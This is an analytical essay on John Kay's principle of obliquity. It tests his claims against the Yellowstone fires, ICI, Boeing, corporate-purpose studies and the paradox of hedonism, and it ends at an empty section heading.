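# Obliquity: John Kay's case for pursuing complex goals indirectly

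## What Kay means by obliquity

Obliquity is the economist John Kay's name for the principle that people often reach complex goals best by aiming at something else. A company that cares about building aircraft may earn more than one that cares about earnings, and a person absorbed in some pursuit may be happier than one who sets out to be happy. Kay contrasts obliquity with directness, in which a person states an objective, compares the available options against it and chooses the best. The idea reached general readers through Kay's essay *Obliquity*, which the *Financial Times* published in January 2004. He expanded it into a book of the same title in March 2010.

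### From company purpose to a general principle

Kay was the first dean of Oxford's Saïd Business School and has been a professor at Oxford, London Business School and the London School of Economics. His argument began with companies. In November 1996, as he recalled in a later lecture, he showed the annual conference of the Confederation of British Industry two mission statements from the chemical company ICI. The older one was about applying chemistry, and the newer one was about maximising value for shareholders. He called the attitudes behind them Mode 1 and Mode 2.

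The following April, in the *South Bank University* annual lecture (1997), Kay argued for Mode 1 using two fishing crews that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had imagined. One crew fishes for the money, and its members leave when they can earn more elsewhere. The other has come to care about fishing well and about one another. Kay thought MacIntyre took it for granted that the mercenary crew would do better commercially. Kay expected the devoted crew to do better, because a catch depends on the flair and initiative of people whom no manager can supervise. His evidence was the Prelude Corporation, once North America's largest lobster producer, which tried to bring modern management to fishing and went bankrupt. One bankruptcy is weak evidence, but the lecture already contained the paradox that an organisation might make more money if money came second. In *The Hugh Ford Management Lecture*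 (1998), Kay attacked the view that business, unlike parenthood or education, has a single measurable purpose.

The word came from James Black, the pharmacologist who discovered beta blockers at ICI and later won a Nobel prize. When Black died in March 2010, Kay described an interview from more than ten years before. Black used to tell colleagues that there were easier ways to make money than drug research, and then, by Kay's estimate, created more shareholder value than anyone else in Europe over the period. Black concluded that you are often "most successful in achieving something when you are trying to do ...", which he called the principle of obliquity. By about 2003 Kay was lecturing on the "paradox of obliquity", still mostly about companies. The 2004 essay also covered warfare, forestry, town planning, football and happiness.

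### Four claims under one name

As the examples multiplied, the word came to cover four different claims. Any of them could be true while the others were false.

In one sense, obliquity means that the best route to a goal may lead away from it. Kay's usual example is the Panama Canal, where a ship bound from the Atlantic to the Pacific travels south-east and comes out about 30 miles east of where it went in. This is no argument against the direct approach because, as Kay himself notes, the builders had comprehensive maps. They knew what they wanted, compared the possible lines and picked a good one. An earlier part of the story does support Kay, since the conquistador Vasco Núñez de Balboa found the crossing while looking for gold, but it is about luck and motive more than geography.

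The much stronger claim, about motives, is that a person or company may get more of one thing by sincerely wanting another. This claim covers Kay's profit-seeking paradox (the most profitable companies are not the most profit-oriented), for which ICI and Boeing are his main examples, and John Stuart Mill's remark that happiness comes to people whose minds are on something else. A profit-maximiser with a good map would willingly take an indirect route and sail south-east, but according to Kay could not match the results of someone who loved aircraft.

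Kay argues that small, revisable steps work better than comprehensive planning. In his book, extracted chapter by chapter in *Obliquity* (Vimal & Sons, 2022), he takes this idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote about "muddling through" in 1959. Lindblom described a "root" method, in which an administrator defines the objectives and then evaluates every option against them in one go, but he thought it unusable for complex policy questions. Administrators instead start from the present situation and compare a few alternatives at a time. Lindblom called this successive limited comparison and considered it a disciplined method.

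Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, supplied the rule for when to stop searching, which is to "satisfice", or accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In *Between Greed and Altruism*, Kay (2021) uses the word for what he saw managers do in practice. He ends the discussion of forests in his 2004 essay with the same idea, that nobody can know, before or after, whether they have found the optimum, so they should be content with a good enough outcome. Simon was more even-handed. In a 1978 passage quoted in Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction*, he describes two ways to satisfice, finding the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and says that neither is better in general.

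Kay argues that everyone seems to plan, even though planning works badly, because much of it is for show. *Decision-making, John Kay's way* starts from a letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised listing the pros and cons of a decision in two columns and weighing them against each other, which Kay calls Franklin's rule. But Franklin also observed that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can always find a reason for what one already wants to do. Constructing the reasoned case after the decision is Franklin's gambit, and Kay admits to having made good money from it. He built economic models for corporate clients and gradually realised that they were using the models to justify conclusions they had already reached. This is convincing about how organisations behave, but it doesn't show whether they would do worse if they followed Franklin's rule honestly.

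The remaining claim is about selection. Many people try many things, and those that happen to fit the environment survive and look as though somebody had designed them. "Evolution is smarter than you are," Kay writes in the book, and then offers "adaptation" as perhaps the better word. This substitution blurs the difference between managers learning from their mistakes and selection removing the companies that made them.

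Kay also concedes in the 2004 essay that it is "almost certainly true" that profit-oriented companies are on average more profitable than others, and very likely that people interested in money are on average richer. In his view, only the outstanding successes are oblique. These two claims are compatible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundred profit-minded firms each earn 8 percent. In another hundred, whose founders love their product, ninety earn 2 percent and ten earn 40 percent. The ten most profitable firms are all in the second group, but that group averages under 6 percent. With these numbers, a founder who couldn't predict whether their firm would be one of those ten would expect to earn more by joining the profit-minded group.

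### Why Kay thinks the direct approach fails

Kay's first reason for obliquity is that high-level goals are usually too indefinite to pursue directly. In *Think oblique*, a newspaper article from March 2010, he retells an old story in which a visitor asks three stonemasons what they are doing. One says he is cutting a stone to shape, another that he is building a great cathedral, and the third that he is working for the glory of God. Kay calls these a basic action, an intermediate goal and a high-level objective, and says all three men were right. The direct approach requires the high-level objective to be definite enough to settle the goals and actions below it, but the wish to glorify God doesn't determine the height of a nave. High-level objectives also have parts that conflict. Reinhold Messner, who climbed Everest alone and without supplemental oxygen in 1980, wanted the view, a hard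 climb, fame and personal satisfaction, and there is no common unit for trading these against one another.

People also discover what they want while pursuing it. Kay's article *Obliquity* (2010), published a month before the book, gives the examples of the telephone and the Sony Walkman, which solved problems their buyers had not known they had. On this view, the masons' three levels influence each other. The objective guides the cutting of the stone, and years of building change the builders' idea of what would glorify God.

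Planners can also fail because they don't understand how things work. The Pruitt-Igoe housing project in St Louis won awards for its modernist architecture, but less than two decades later demolition contractors blew it up. Kay says it failed because the planners designed for the functions of a house and did not understand how neighbours live together.

Last, other people react to motives as well as to actions. A friend and a salesman hoping to sell mutual funds might both buy someone a drink, but that person can usually tell their motives apart.

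Better data and models would weaken Kay's case against planning much more than his case about motives. Kay (2005), in *Business Purpose, Instrumentality, and Obliquity*, wrote that if businesses knew far more than they ever can, they could choose the strategy with the highest net present value (the worth today of all future returns) and calculate exactly how much to spend on good relations with their communities. On this argument, the direct approach fails because businesses know too little. The salesman's problem would remain even with perfect information, because people who noticed he was a salesman would still treat him as one.

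### When the direct approach is right

Kay writes that directness is appropriate when the environment is stable, the objective is one-dimensional and transparent, and one can tell whether and when it has been achieved. Sudoku meets these conditions because it has one solution, the solver can recognise it, and nobody interferes. Another case that meets them appears at the end of the 2004 essay. The Canadian Pacific Railway offered $5,000 and naming rights to anyone who found a pass through the Selkirk Mountains. Nobody knew the terrain beforehand, but the cash incentive worked, and Major A. B. Rogers found a pass.

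Kay applied obliquity more broadly over time. In 2004 he called it inevitable where the environment is complex and changing, purposes conflict, and nobody can judge success even in hindsight. This left open many cases that meet only some of these conditions, such as pursuing a single clear aim in a fast-moving market. By 2010 he had added "And only then" to his conditions for directness, so that obliquity covered all of these cases too. He offers no separate argument for this in the article.

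Chess is a difficult case for the stricter version. Its rules are fixed, it has one aim and checkmate is unmistakable, so it meets all three conditions for directness. But Kay also prescribes obliquity whenever results depend on how others respond, and a chess opponent responds to every move. He favored obliquity for chess because skilled players easily beat a simple program that applies the rules without error, and because the best computers at the time were only about as good as the best humans. Chess programs have long been better than every human player, so a rival who reacts is evidently not enough, on its own, to make calculation a bad idea.

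### The Yellowstone fires

Kay's fullest example outside business is forest fire. In the essay, he says the US National Park Service adopted a zero-tolerance policy in the late 19th century and put out every fire, however small, but the number of fires rose. Computer simulations suggested that this was because most fires are small and go out by themselves, consuming undergrowth and creating firebreaks that limit later fires. In 1972 the Service changed its policy, fighting man-made fires but letting natural ones burn. Sixteen years later, in extreme drought, several fires merged and swept through Yellowstone National Park. Some 25,000 firefighters fought them at a cost of $120 million, and more than a third of the park's vegetation burned. Rangers now use their judgment about which fires to tackle. Kay states the lesson more strongly in the book, where he says Yellowstone blazed because people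 had imposed a direct solution, and extinguishing every fire had made the forest more vulnerable.

The great fires came after the Service had given up total suppression, so the old policy could be to blame only if it had left enough extra fuel to matter. In *Historical Perspective on the Yellowstone Fires of 1988*, Romme and Despain (1989) used tree rings and park records to compare 1988 with the previous 350 years, and found comparable fires in the early 1700s, long before the park existed. That same year, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *The Nature of Yellowstone’s Fire* that the two scientists rejected the fuel build-up theory and saw 1988 as roughly the kind of event to expect every 200 to 300 years, whatever people did.

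The dates make this plausible. According to *The Fires and Fire Policy* (1989), park staff fought all fires from 1872 to 1971 but had no consistent success in the forests until aircraft arrived after the Second World War, so suppression was effective for about 25 years. Fuel in these forests builds up over centuries. According to the National Park Service's *Wildland Fire History Yellowstone Fire Regime*, 80 percent of Yellowstone's forest fires occur in stands more than 250 years old. The new policy of 1972 was also narrower than Kay implies, since at first it covered only 15 percent of the park.

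Later research supported this. Romme, Boyce and Gresswell (2011), in *Twenty Years After the 1988 Yellowstone Fires*, concluded that weather and climate control fire in these high forests more than fuel does. The summer of 1988 was the driest on record in the park, and the fires stopped when snow fell in September. The forest also recovered quickly, and most shrubs and herbs resprouted from surviving roots within three years.

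Kay's mechanism does operate elsewhere. Dry pine forests at lower elevations used to burn often and gently, and a century of firefighting let fuel accumulate there. In the simulations of *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, as fuels became drier, the area burning each year doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years under none. Field evidence is thinner because long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare, as *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* notes. The general point about suppression is sound, but Kay applied it to a forest where it explains little. He saw a bad outcome follow a direct policy and concluded that the policy had caused it, which is the kind of inference he warns against in the book's chapter on history.

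### What would count against it

Omar Malik's review of *Obliquity* (2010) is mostly friendly, but it complains that Kay stretches the definition to include cunning, lateral thinking and Basil Liddell Hart's indirect military strategy, and that he chooses only examples that support him. Malik could have gone further. If a detour, a surprise attack, a sincere enthusiasm, a process of trial and error and a city without a planner all count as oblique, then Kay could find something oblique in nearly every success and someone with a plan in nearly every failure.

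Kay's idea can make good and bad decisions easy to tell apart only in hindsight. *Obliquity Coda* (2011), a blog post, discusses his view that the right way to judge the invasion of Iraq in advance was to distrust the people deciding on it. Kay gave no reason, available at the time, for distrusting them. The post says such advice is easy after the event and "impossibly unspecific ex ante". Some of Kay's better evidence has a related weakness. He cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' political predictions for two decades and found that eclectic thinkers were right more often than those with one big idea. This finding is about forecasting and doesn't show whether people should pursue their goals indirectly.

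A fair test would label a company, a person or a policy as direct or oblique before anyone knew the outcome, and would assess each claim separately. The claim about routes is almost impossible to refute if it is only that the best path *may* lead away from the goal. To be informative, it must include how often this happens, and it would be false if the obvious path usually proved best even in difficult terrain.

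The claim about motives would be false if the people or firms that most wanted profit or happiness got at least as much of it as those with similar talents and opportunities who wanted something else. Kay nearly grants this for profit in his concession about averages.

Planning would be better than step-by-step adjustment if, in the shifting conditions Kay has in mind, planners who started with the same information reached their aims more often. They surely do for some projects, such as a canal, which can't carry ships until it is finished.

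Kay's claim about selection would be wrong if founders' initial written plans predicted which companies prospered. Even if he is right, a founder can do little with the knowledge, because selection improves companies as a group by closing the ones that guessed wrong, and no founder can tell beforehand which those are.

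## Companies that made shareholder value their aim

The main evidence for Kay's profit-seeking paradox comes from ICI and Boeing. Kay argues that both companies prospered while their managers cared about chemistry and aircraft, and declined once they cared chiefly about shareholders. Both did get into serious trouble, but the dates and share prices fit his account less well than he suggests. Each company looks like a success or a failure depending on the year one checks.

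### ICI

Four British companies merged in 1926 to form ICI, Britain's leading industrial company for most of the century. In the late 1980s its stated aim was to be the world's leading chemical company through "the innovative and responsible application of chemistry", which would in turn create wealth for shareholders, employees, customers and communities. In 1991 Hanson, a conglomerate that took over sluggish manufacturers, bought about 3 percent of ICI's shares. ICI fought Hanson off, but its managers became much more attentive to the stock market. In June 1993 they split off the drug and agrochemical businesses as a new company, Zeneca. By 1994 ICI's objective was to maximise value for shareholders by focusing on businesses in which it already led.

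The remaining businesses were mostly in slow-growing bulk chemicals. The managers planned to sell these and buy faster-growing speciality businesses, but Kay (2003) recounts in *The high cost of ICI's fall from grace* that they found it easier to buy at high prices than to sell at low ones. In 1997 they paid Unilever about £5 billion for its speciality chemicals business. ICI's shares reached a record 1,244p the following May. Within a year they had almost halved, and the company's debts nearly equalled its market value, according to The Independent's *Company of the Week*. The Independent reported in *Profit warning sends ICI shares tumbling to a 28-year low* that a profit warning in March 2003 sent the shares down 39 percent to 94p, their lowest since 1975.

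ICI stayed in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, until 20 December 2007, when the Dutch company AkzoNobel was taking it over, according to FTSE Russell's *FTSE 100 Historic Additions and Deletions* (2025). Kay often says that it dropped out in early 2003, but *Invensys and BA bow out of FTSE 100 index* (Foley, 2003) names the four companies that lost their places that March, and ICI isn't among them. The mistake makes the collapse look final, but the shares recovered. They were at 220p by early 2004, according to The Independent's *ICI paints brighter picture as demand begins to rise*, and AkzoNobel paid 670p a share in January 2008, about seven times the 2003 low. People who bought at the peak did lose a lot of money, but Kay leaves out the recovery when he calls the decline after the peak "relentless" in *The Big Winners*, an extract from the 2010 book.

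Kay was already comparing the two mission statements before any of this happened. In the April 1997 lecture, he argued that the older attitude would serve everyone better in the long run, including shareholders. But his specific prediction was about Zeneca. The City expected a rival such as Bayer or Roche to buy it within months, and Kay said it "will die" because British institutions were too ready to sell. He repeated this in December in *A Stakeholding Society*. Zeneca instead merged with the Swedish company Astra in 1999, and its shareholders received 53.5 percent of the new AstraZeneca.

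Zeneca also complicates the claim that ICI's new aim destroyed shareholder value, because ICI's shareholders received the Zeneca shares. Kay conceded in 2003 that these shares had done well enough for the original shareholders "not to have fared too badly overall". He had remarked in 1997 that Zeneca generated as much shareholder value in five years as ICI's drug division had in its whole history. The demerger, which was the first big step of the shareholder-value period, seems to have worked.

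Kay replies that Zeneca was selling the results of research that the older ICI had paid for. A company that confined itself to fields where it already led would have closed the drug business, which lost money for twenty years. I think this is the strongest part of the ICI story, though people who want profit also pay for research that takes many years. Kay makes this point himself in *The Corporation in the 21st Century* (2024), where he writes that venture capitalists cluster around academics with promising ideas and that drug companies invest heavily in products that mostly fail.

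The older ICI was also less healthy and less oblique than Kay's contrast requires. In *Chain reaction that burned out ICI*, Kay says the company had grown "fat and lazy" before its board appointed a reforming chief executive in 1982. According to the 2010 extract, James Black left for a competitor decades before the new mission statement because he was frustrated that ICI put profit ahead of science.

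Several of ICI's later problems had little to do with anyone's motives. Asian demand fell in the late 1990s, and the price of an important raw material rose 35 percent before the 2003 warning. A failed software project at ICI's Dutch flavours and fragrances business left staff unable to find ingredients, and large customers went elsewhere (Information Age, *Supply chain implementation ravages ICI*). Managers who loved chemistry could also have overpaid Unilever or mishandled the software project. Kay doesn't compare ICI with similar chemical companies that kept their older aims, as he would need to do to separate these causes from the change of aim.

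### Boeing

Bill Allen, who ran Boeing from 1945 to 1968, said that he and his colleagues ate, breathed and slept the world of aeronautics. When a director asked what return the company expected on the 747, a manager replied that there had been some studies but he couldn't remember the results. Boeing went on to dominate civil aviation. After it acquired its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, its chief executive, Phil Condit, announced that the company would now measure its success by unit cost, return on investment and shareholder return. Boeing became more cautious about new airliners and moved towards military work, and Airbus overtook it in civil orders. Condit resigned in December 2003 amid allegations of corruption over Pentagon contracts.

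Kay told this in 2004 as a story of decline and gave three share prices to support it. He told the same story in his 2010 book with different prices.

| Boeing share price | 2004 essay | 2010 book |
|---|---|---|
| When Condit took over | $48 | $32 |
| At its height under Condit | $70 | $59 |
| When Condit resigned | $38 | $34 |
| Change over his tenure | −21% | +6% |

Shareholders lost a fifth of their money under Condit according to the first set of prices, but made a small gain according to the second. The lower figures look as if they have been adjusted for later dividends, which would reduce the older prices most. Boeing's shares traded at about $40, adjusted for a 1997 split, when Condit became chief executive in April 1996. The $48 figure is therefore too high, and the price barely changed during his tenure. The American stock market rose by more than half over the same period, so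 Kay is right that Boeing did badly.

In the 2010 extract, Kay writes that Condit's successors "once again emphasised civil aviation", and that by 2008 Boeing had regained its lead over Airbus and its earlier share price. The first successor was Harry Stonecipher, who had come from McDonnell Douglas. In his more recent account, Kay counts Stonecipher among the people who ruined Boeing. *Against the cult of profit* (Smith, 2024), a review of Kay's 2024 book, quotes Stonecipher's boast that he had changed the culture of a great engineering firm because people invest in a company to make money. Kay thus first treated the years after Condit as a return to the oblique approach, but later treated them as part of the direct one.

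Boeing's 737 MAX, an update of a fifty-year-old design, changed Kay's account. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing had concealed the existence of the software involved from pilots. In *Should Companies Have A Social Responsibility To Be “Great Businesses”?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, Kay said that a MAX fell out of the sky in 2019 "and so did the Boeing share price". In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight.

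Judged by its share price, Boeing's shareholder-value policy looked very successful just before the second crash. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the crash, the shares closed at a record of about $440. That was more than ten times their price when Condit took over, while the S&P 500 index had risen only about fourfold. By the end of 2024 the shares were at $177, about four times the starting price, and the index had risen ninefold. Boeing then began to recover again. In 2025 it took more net orders than Airbus, although Airbus still delivered more aircraft.

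A defender of Kay could say that the 2019 price was high only because investors didn't know what was wrong with the aircraft. That seems right to me, and it is a good reason to trust the later verdict more. But by the same reasoning, the share prices Kay quoted in 2004 and 2010 could not have settled the question either.

Kay gives a clearer explanation of how pursuing profit may have hurt Marks & Spencer. In *Lessons from ICI's transformation*, he says the retailer tried to meet the stock market's demand for growth in the 1990s by squeezing its suppliers, spending less on its shops and straining its customers' belief that they were getting good value. In spring 1998 it achieved its highest ever profit margin. Within months its sales fell, and its profits and share price collapsed. The pursuit of profit plausibly did cause this collapse. But someone trying to maximise profit over twenty years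 would not have run down the company's reputation for one good year, so the case is mainly evidence against short-term targets.

### *Built to Last* and the halo effect

Kay also compares companies in the same industry, using *Built to Last*, a 1994 bestseller by the business writers Jim Collins and Jerry Porras. They asked chief executives which companies they admired as visionary, chose eighteen, and paired each with a less celebrated rival. By their calculation, a dollar invested in the visionary companies in 1926 had become $6,356 by 1990, against $955 for the rivals. In one pair, George Merck of Merck said that medicine was for the people and that profits followed, whereas John McKeen of Pfizer wanted to get profit out of everything the company did. Kay reports that the company that stressed profit more made less of it in this pair and in three others: Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments,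 Procter & Gamble and Colgate, and Marriott and Howard Johnson.

Collins and Porras's sample has survivorship bias. The chief executives who nominated companies in 1989 admired those that had already done well, so high returns before 1990 were almost guaranteed. Nobody would have nominated a company that had equally noble aims but went bankrupt in 1950.

Phil Rosenzweig, a business school professor, added a second criticism in his 2007 book *The Halo Effect*. Researchers get much of what they know about a company's culture from journalists and interviewees who already know how the company has performed. These people call a culture principled when profits are high and complacent when profits fall. Kay's book also warns of this halo effect.

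ICI was admired for a while. Before the crash of 2003, Pitcher, in *ICI’s brave decision to leave the past behind*, wrote that the chief executive had "cracked it" and that the move into speciality chemicals was working. Ronald Hampel, the outgoing chairman, had already complained about how quickly opinions of the strategy changed, saying, "If it was brilliant in May it most certainly was not stupid in October."

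Rosenzweig found that fewer than half of Collins and Porras's companies beat the S&P 500 over the following decade. If Collins and Porras had found the causes of success, their companies should have continued to do better than others. Texas Instruments is now worth more than the two companies Hewlett-Packard split into. The eighteen also included Boeing and Citicorp, whose successor, Citigroup, needed a government rescue in 2008.

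Kay acknowledges some of these declines but attributes them to a change of aim. Merck had to withdraw its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after doctors linked it to heart problems, and he points out that Merck's chairman had by then declared the company "totally focused on growth". That may well be part of the explanation, but any failed company's annual reports will probably contain a sentence about growth or shareholders. Johnson & Johnson is harder to explain this way. In 2010 Kay used it as an example of an oblique company that created enormous value, citing its 1943 credo, which puts doctors and patients first and shareholders last. In the 2024 book he reports that the company, which had kept the credo throughout, agreed to pay $5 billion towards an opioid settlement.

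### Averages and outliers

Kay concedes that profit-oriented companies are probably more profitable on average, so his claim is only about outstanding successes. Differences in how much returns vary could largely explain those successes, whatever the companies' motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the annual returns of profit-oriented companies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 5. The other companies have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 10, so they do slightly worse on average but vary more.

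About 0.003 percent of the profit-oriented companies will earn more than 30 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of the oblique companies. If the groups are the same size, a magazine that profiles companies earning over 30 percent will find more than 400 oblique companies for every profit-oriented one. It will probably not profile the companies that return less than −10 percent, which include 3.6 percent of the oblique companies and about 0.003 percent of the profit-oriented ones.

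Survivorship bias can even reverse which group has the higher average return. If every company with a negative return closes and drops out of the records, the remaining oblique companies average 11.7 percent and the profit-oriented ones 10.3 percent. In this example, a researcher who studied only survivors would wrongly conclude that caring less about profit makes a typical company more profitable.

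Whether obliquity is good advice then depends on what someone needs. With these numbers, a founder who will be satisfied only by a return above 15 percent has about a 24 percent chance of getting it in the oblique group and a 16 percent chance in the profit-oriented group. The profit-oriented group is better for a founder who must avoid a disaster, and for an investor who holds hundreds of companies and cares about the average.

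In *Trump 2.0 will see corporations tempted by shareholder primacy even more*, Kay (2025) still uses admired founders who set out to build great businesses, from Andrew Carnegie to Elon Musk, as evidence. He was more careful in his 2004 essay, where he wrote that for every Bill Gates or Sam Walton there are a hundred people with similar ambitions, and not necessarily much less talent, whom nobody hears about.

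### Why a different motive might pay

Greater variation could explain Kay's pattern by itself, but he also argues that motives affect results. He starts from a remark by Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century Archbishop of Dublin, that honesty is the best policy but that someone who is honest for that reason is not an honest man. Such a person will cheat when he can gain by it, and other people know this, so they watch him, insist on contracts and offer their best opportunities to someone else. A person who is honest by character avoids this distrust, and may end up richer because he didn't base his honesty on what he could gain.

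Kay gives the example of Marks & Spencer, which began to serve its staff cheap, good meals after Simon Marks visited a shop where an assistant fainted from hunger. A modern company might offer the same meals after calculating that they would reduce staff turnover. Kay thinks employees can usually tell the difference, and work harder for an employer who cares about them. He also cites Johnson & Johnson, where fairly junior employees began to withdraw Tylenol in 1982 after someone put cyanide in its capsules. They didn't wait for a cost estimate because they were confident that their bosses would support them.

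The argument holds only if other people are good at detecting motives. Otherwise, a company can get the benefits by pretending. Podcast co-host Luigi Zingales, an economist, wondered whether a company that aims at profit while claiming not to is "playing a deception game". He also complained that the 2024 book offers only a few anecdotes to show that doing the right thing works out. Even if people detect motives perfectly, a board can't follow Kay's advice by deciding to care because caring pays, since that is the attitude Whately described. It could, however, hire managers who already care about something other than profit, and Kay said on the podcast that he would recruit people who want to do a great job.

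The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that hiring such a manager can raise profit even if nobody cares about sincerity. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 130 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 40 units, the price is 50, and each firm earns a profit of 1,600.

Now suppose one firm's owners openly reward their manager for profit plus an extra 30 for every unit sold. The manager behaves as though a unit cost 30 less than it does, and produces 60. The rival anticipates this, and its most profitable response is to cut back to 30 units. The price falls to 40. The first firm earns 1,800 before the manager's bonus, and the rival earns 900. The bonus needn't use up the gain, because a manager who receives a thousandth of the combined profit and sales reward, or 3.6 in this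 case, will make the same choices.

This is close to a proof that a firm can earn more profit if its manager wants something besides profit. But it works by deterring a competitor, which must see the reward scheme and believe it will last. The competitor can also adopt the scheme itself. If both firms choose their bonuses strategically, each settles on 24 per unit and earns 1,152, less than if neither had used a bonus. Neither gains by dropping its bonus alone, since it would then earn only 1,024. The owners in Vickers's model also pursue profit directly, by calculating which manager will bring them the most.

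### Evidence from many companies

The best-known large study of corporate purpose gives Kay partial support. In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim used about 500,000 survey responses from employees of American companies. They counted a company as high in purpose if its employees found their work meaningful and were proud of what the company did. Purpose measured this way had no relationship with financial performance.

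They then looked separately at high-purpose companies whose employees also said management was clear about its expectations and direction. These companies did have better accounting results and stock returns in later years, even after the researchers controlled for current performance. The relationship came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives or hourly workers. This fits Kay's view that commitment throughout an organisation is valuable. But a direct approach would also recommend clear direction from above, and employees can find meaning in their work at a company that cares a great deal about profit.

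In a 2015 paper, Zingales, Luigi Guiso and Paola Sapienza found that the values large American companies advertised on their websites were unrelated to performance. Companies did perform better when their employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. The first finding weakens the argument from ICI's mission statements, and the second supports the one from Whately fairly well.

Both studies rely on employees' opinions, which may be more favorable because a company is doing well. Alex Edmans reduced this problem in a 2011 paper by starting with a published list of the best American companies to work for and measuring their stock returns afterwards. From 1984 to 2009, the stocks returned 3.5 percent a year more than their risk would predict, and 2.1 percent more than their industries. Treating employees well therefore seems to have been good for shareholders. But the data don't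 show that managers had to care about employees for their own sake, because they can't distinguish managers who did from those who treated employees well purely to raise profit.

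## People who try to be happy

Kay makes the same argument about happiness, where it is much older. Philosophers call it the paradox of hedonism, the claim that people who aim directly at happiness miss it. Psychologists have tested it in experiments, but the evidence is better for a narrower claim, that people can spoil a good experience by worrying about whether they are happy enough.

### Mill, Butler and Sidgwick

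Kay's main authority is the utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill. In 1826, when he was 20 and working for political reform, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he wanted came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. In a passage Kay quotes from the *Autobiography* (1873), Mill says this led him to believe that the only happy people are those who think about something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind or an art they pursue for its own sake, and that "aiming thus at something else, they find happiness by the way."

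Mill's own story only partly supports the theory. He was already devoted to improving mankind when he became depressed, so having an aim other than happiness was not enough to keep him happy. His recovery fits the theory better. At his worst he read all of Byron, hoping it would make him feel something, but it didn't help. Later he picked up Wordsworth out of curiosity, expecting no relief, and the poems helped him greatly. But Mill also thought Byron's state of mind was too like his own, so the change of poet may have mattered more than the change of motive.

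Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had given a reason for the paradox in a sermon published in 1726. People enjoy eating because they are hungry, and enjoy helping a friend because they want the friend to do well. A general desire for happiness can't replace these particular desires, because happiness comes from satisfying them. Someone who wanted only to be happy would therefore have no way of becoming happy. This shows that people need other desires, but it doesn't show that they should stop wanting happiness.

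Henry Sidgwick named the paradox in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and explained it with games. Before a game, a player may want only an enjoyable contest and not care who wins, but to enjoy it fully he has to want to win while he is playing. Sidgwick thought the paradox hardly applied to passive physical pleasures. He also thought it caused little trouble in practice, because a person who knows about it can choose a game for fun and then become absorbed in playing.

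### How happiness can remain the goal

Mill thought people shouldn't aim at happiness, but he also wrote that he never doubted it was "the test of all rules of conduct, and the end of life". That sentence comes immediately before the ones Kay quotes, and Conversational Leadership's *The Indirect Path to Happiness* includes it. Two philosophers showed in 1984 how these seemingly contradictory claims can both be true.

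Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguished two ways in which a theory about what to aim for can defeat itself. It is directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it achieve its aims less well as a result. It is indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she becomes exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. If Kate's goal is the happiest life she can have, she should keep a desire that sometimes makes her act against that goal, and there is no contradiction in her doing so.

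Peter Railton separates the standard for judging a life from the motive for each act. A subjective hedonist tries to work out before acting which option will make him happiest. An objective hedonist does whatever will in fact make him happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" wants the happiest life available but seldom thinks about this when he acts, though he would change his life if he came to believe another would be happier. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is ruining his game. The player learns to love tennis for its own sake, on a professional's advice, and plays better.

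The paradox is then practical advice about when to think about happiness, and it is more compatible with directness than Kay suggests. A sophisticated hedonist can compare two careers by how happy each would probably make her, choose one, and then concentrate on the work. Her choice of career fits Kay's definition of the direct approach.

Friendship is a harder case for the sophisticated hedonist. Kay writes that a satisfying life depends above all on good relationships, and that people miss the point if they seek these mainly for their own happiness. A friend might well object to learning that the hedonist would leave if the friendship stopped making him happy. But a hedonist can become so attached to his friends that he would stay through bad times, and he may have a happier life because of it. Like Kate, he would then have a desire that sometimes makes him less happy.

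### Happy moments and happy lives

Kay's modern evidence comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who paged people during the day and had them write down what they were doing and how they felt, a method he called experience sampling. People reported little contentment while watching television. They were most satisfied when a challenging but manageable task took up all their skill, a state he called flow. *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, by Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, quotes Csikszentmihalyi as saying that people in flow are too involved to consider whether they are happy, and only afterwards describe the state as extremely positive.

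Csikszentmihalyi's research is good evidence that absorbing activities are satisfying, but it doesn't show that people should avoid aiming at happiness. Someone who wanted only to be happy could read it and decide to take up chess instead of watching television.

Kay's other example is Reinhold Messner, who wrote that he felt "No despair, no happiness, no anxiety" on his solo climb of Everest. Kay points out that mountaineers don't claim to enjoy being cold and short of oxygen, but are immensely happy to have made a difficult climb. Similarly, people report being happier at work than while caring for a child, yet many call bringing up their children the best experience of their lives. Kay believes both reports because he thinks happiness is more than the sum of happy moments.

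That seems right, but it makes Csikszentmihalyi's evidence harder to use. Pager reports can show how people feel while they watch television or look after a child, but not whether they will later judge their lives happy. Kay relies on these reports to criticise television, yet sets them aside for parents and mountaineers. Messner's case also has survivorship bias, because climbers who died, like his brother Günther on Nanga Parbat in 1970, can't be asked whether the attempt made them happy.

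Kay also says the philosopher Robert Nozick believed that people can only reach real happiness indirectly. Nozick famously imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life. If he was right, people want more than pleasant experiences. But this argument is about what is worth wanting, and doesn't show that people who aim at happiness fail to get it.

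### Experiments on trying to be happy

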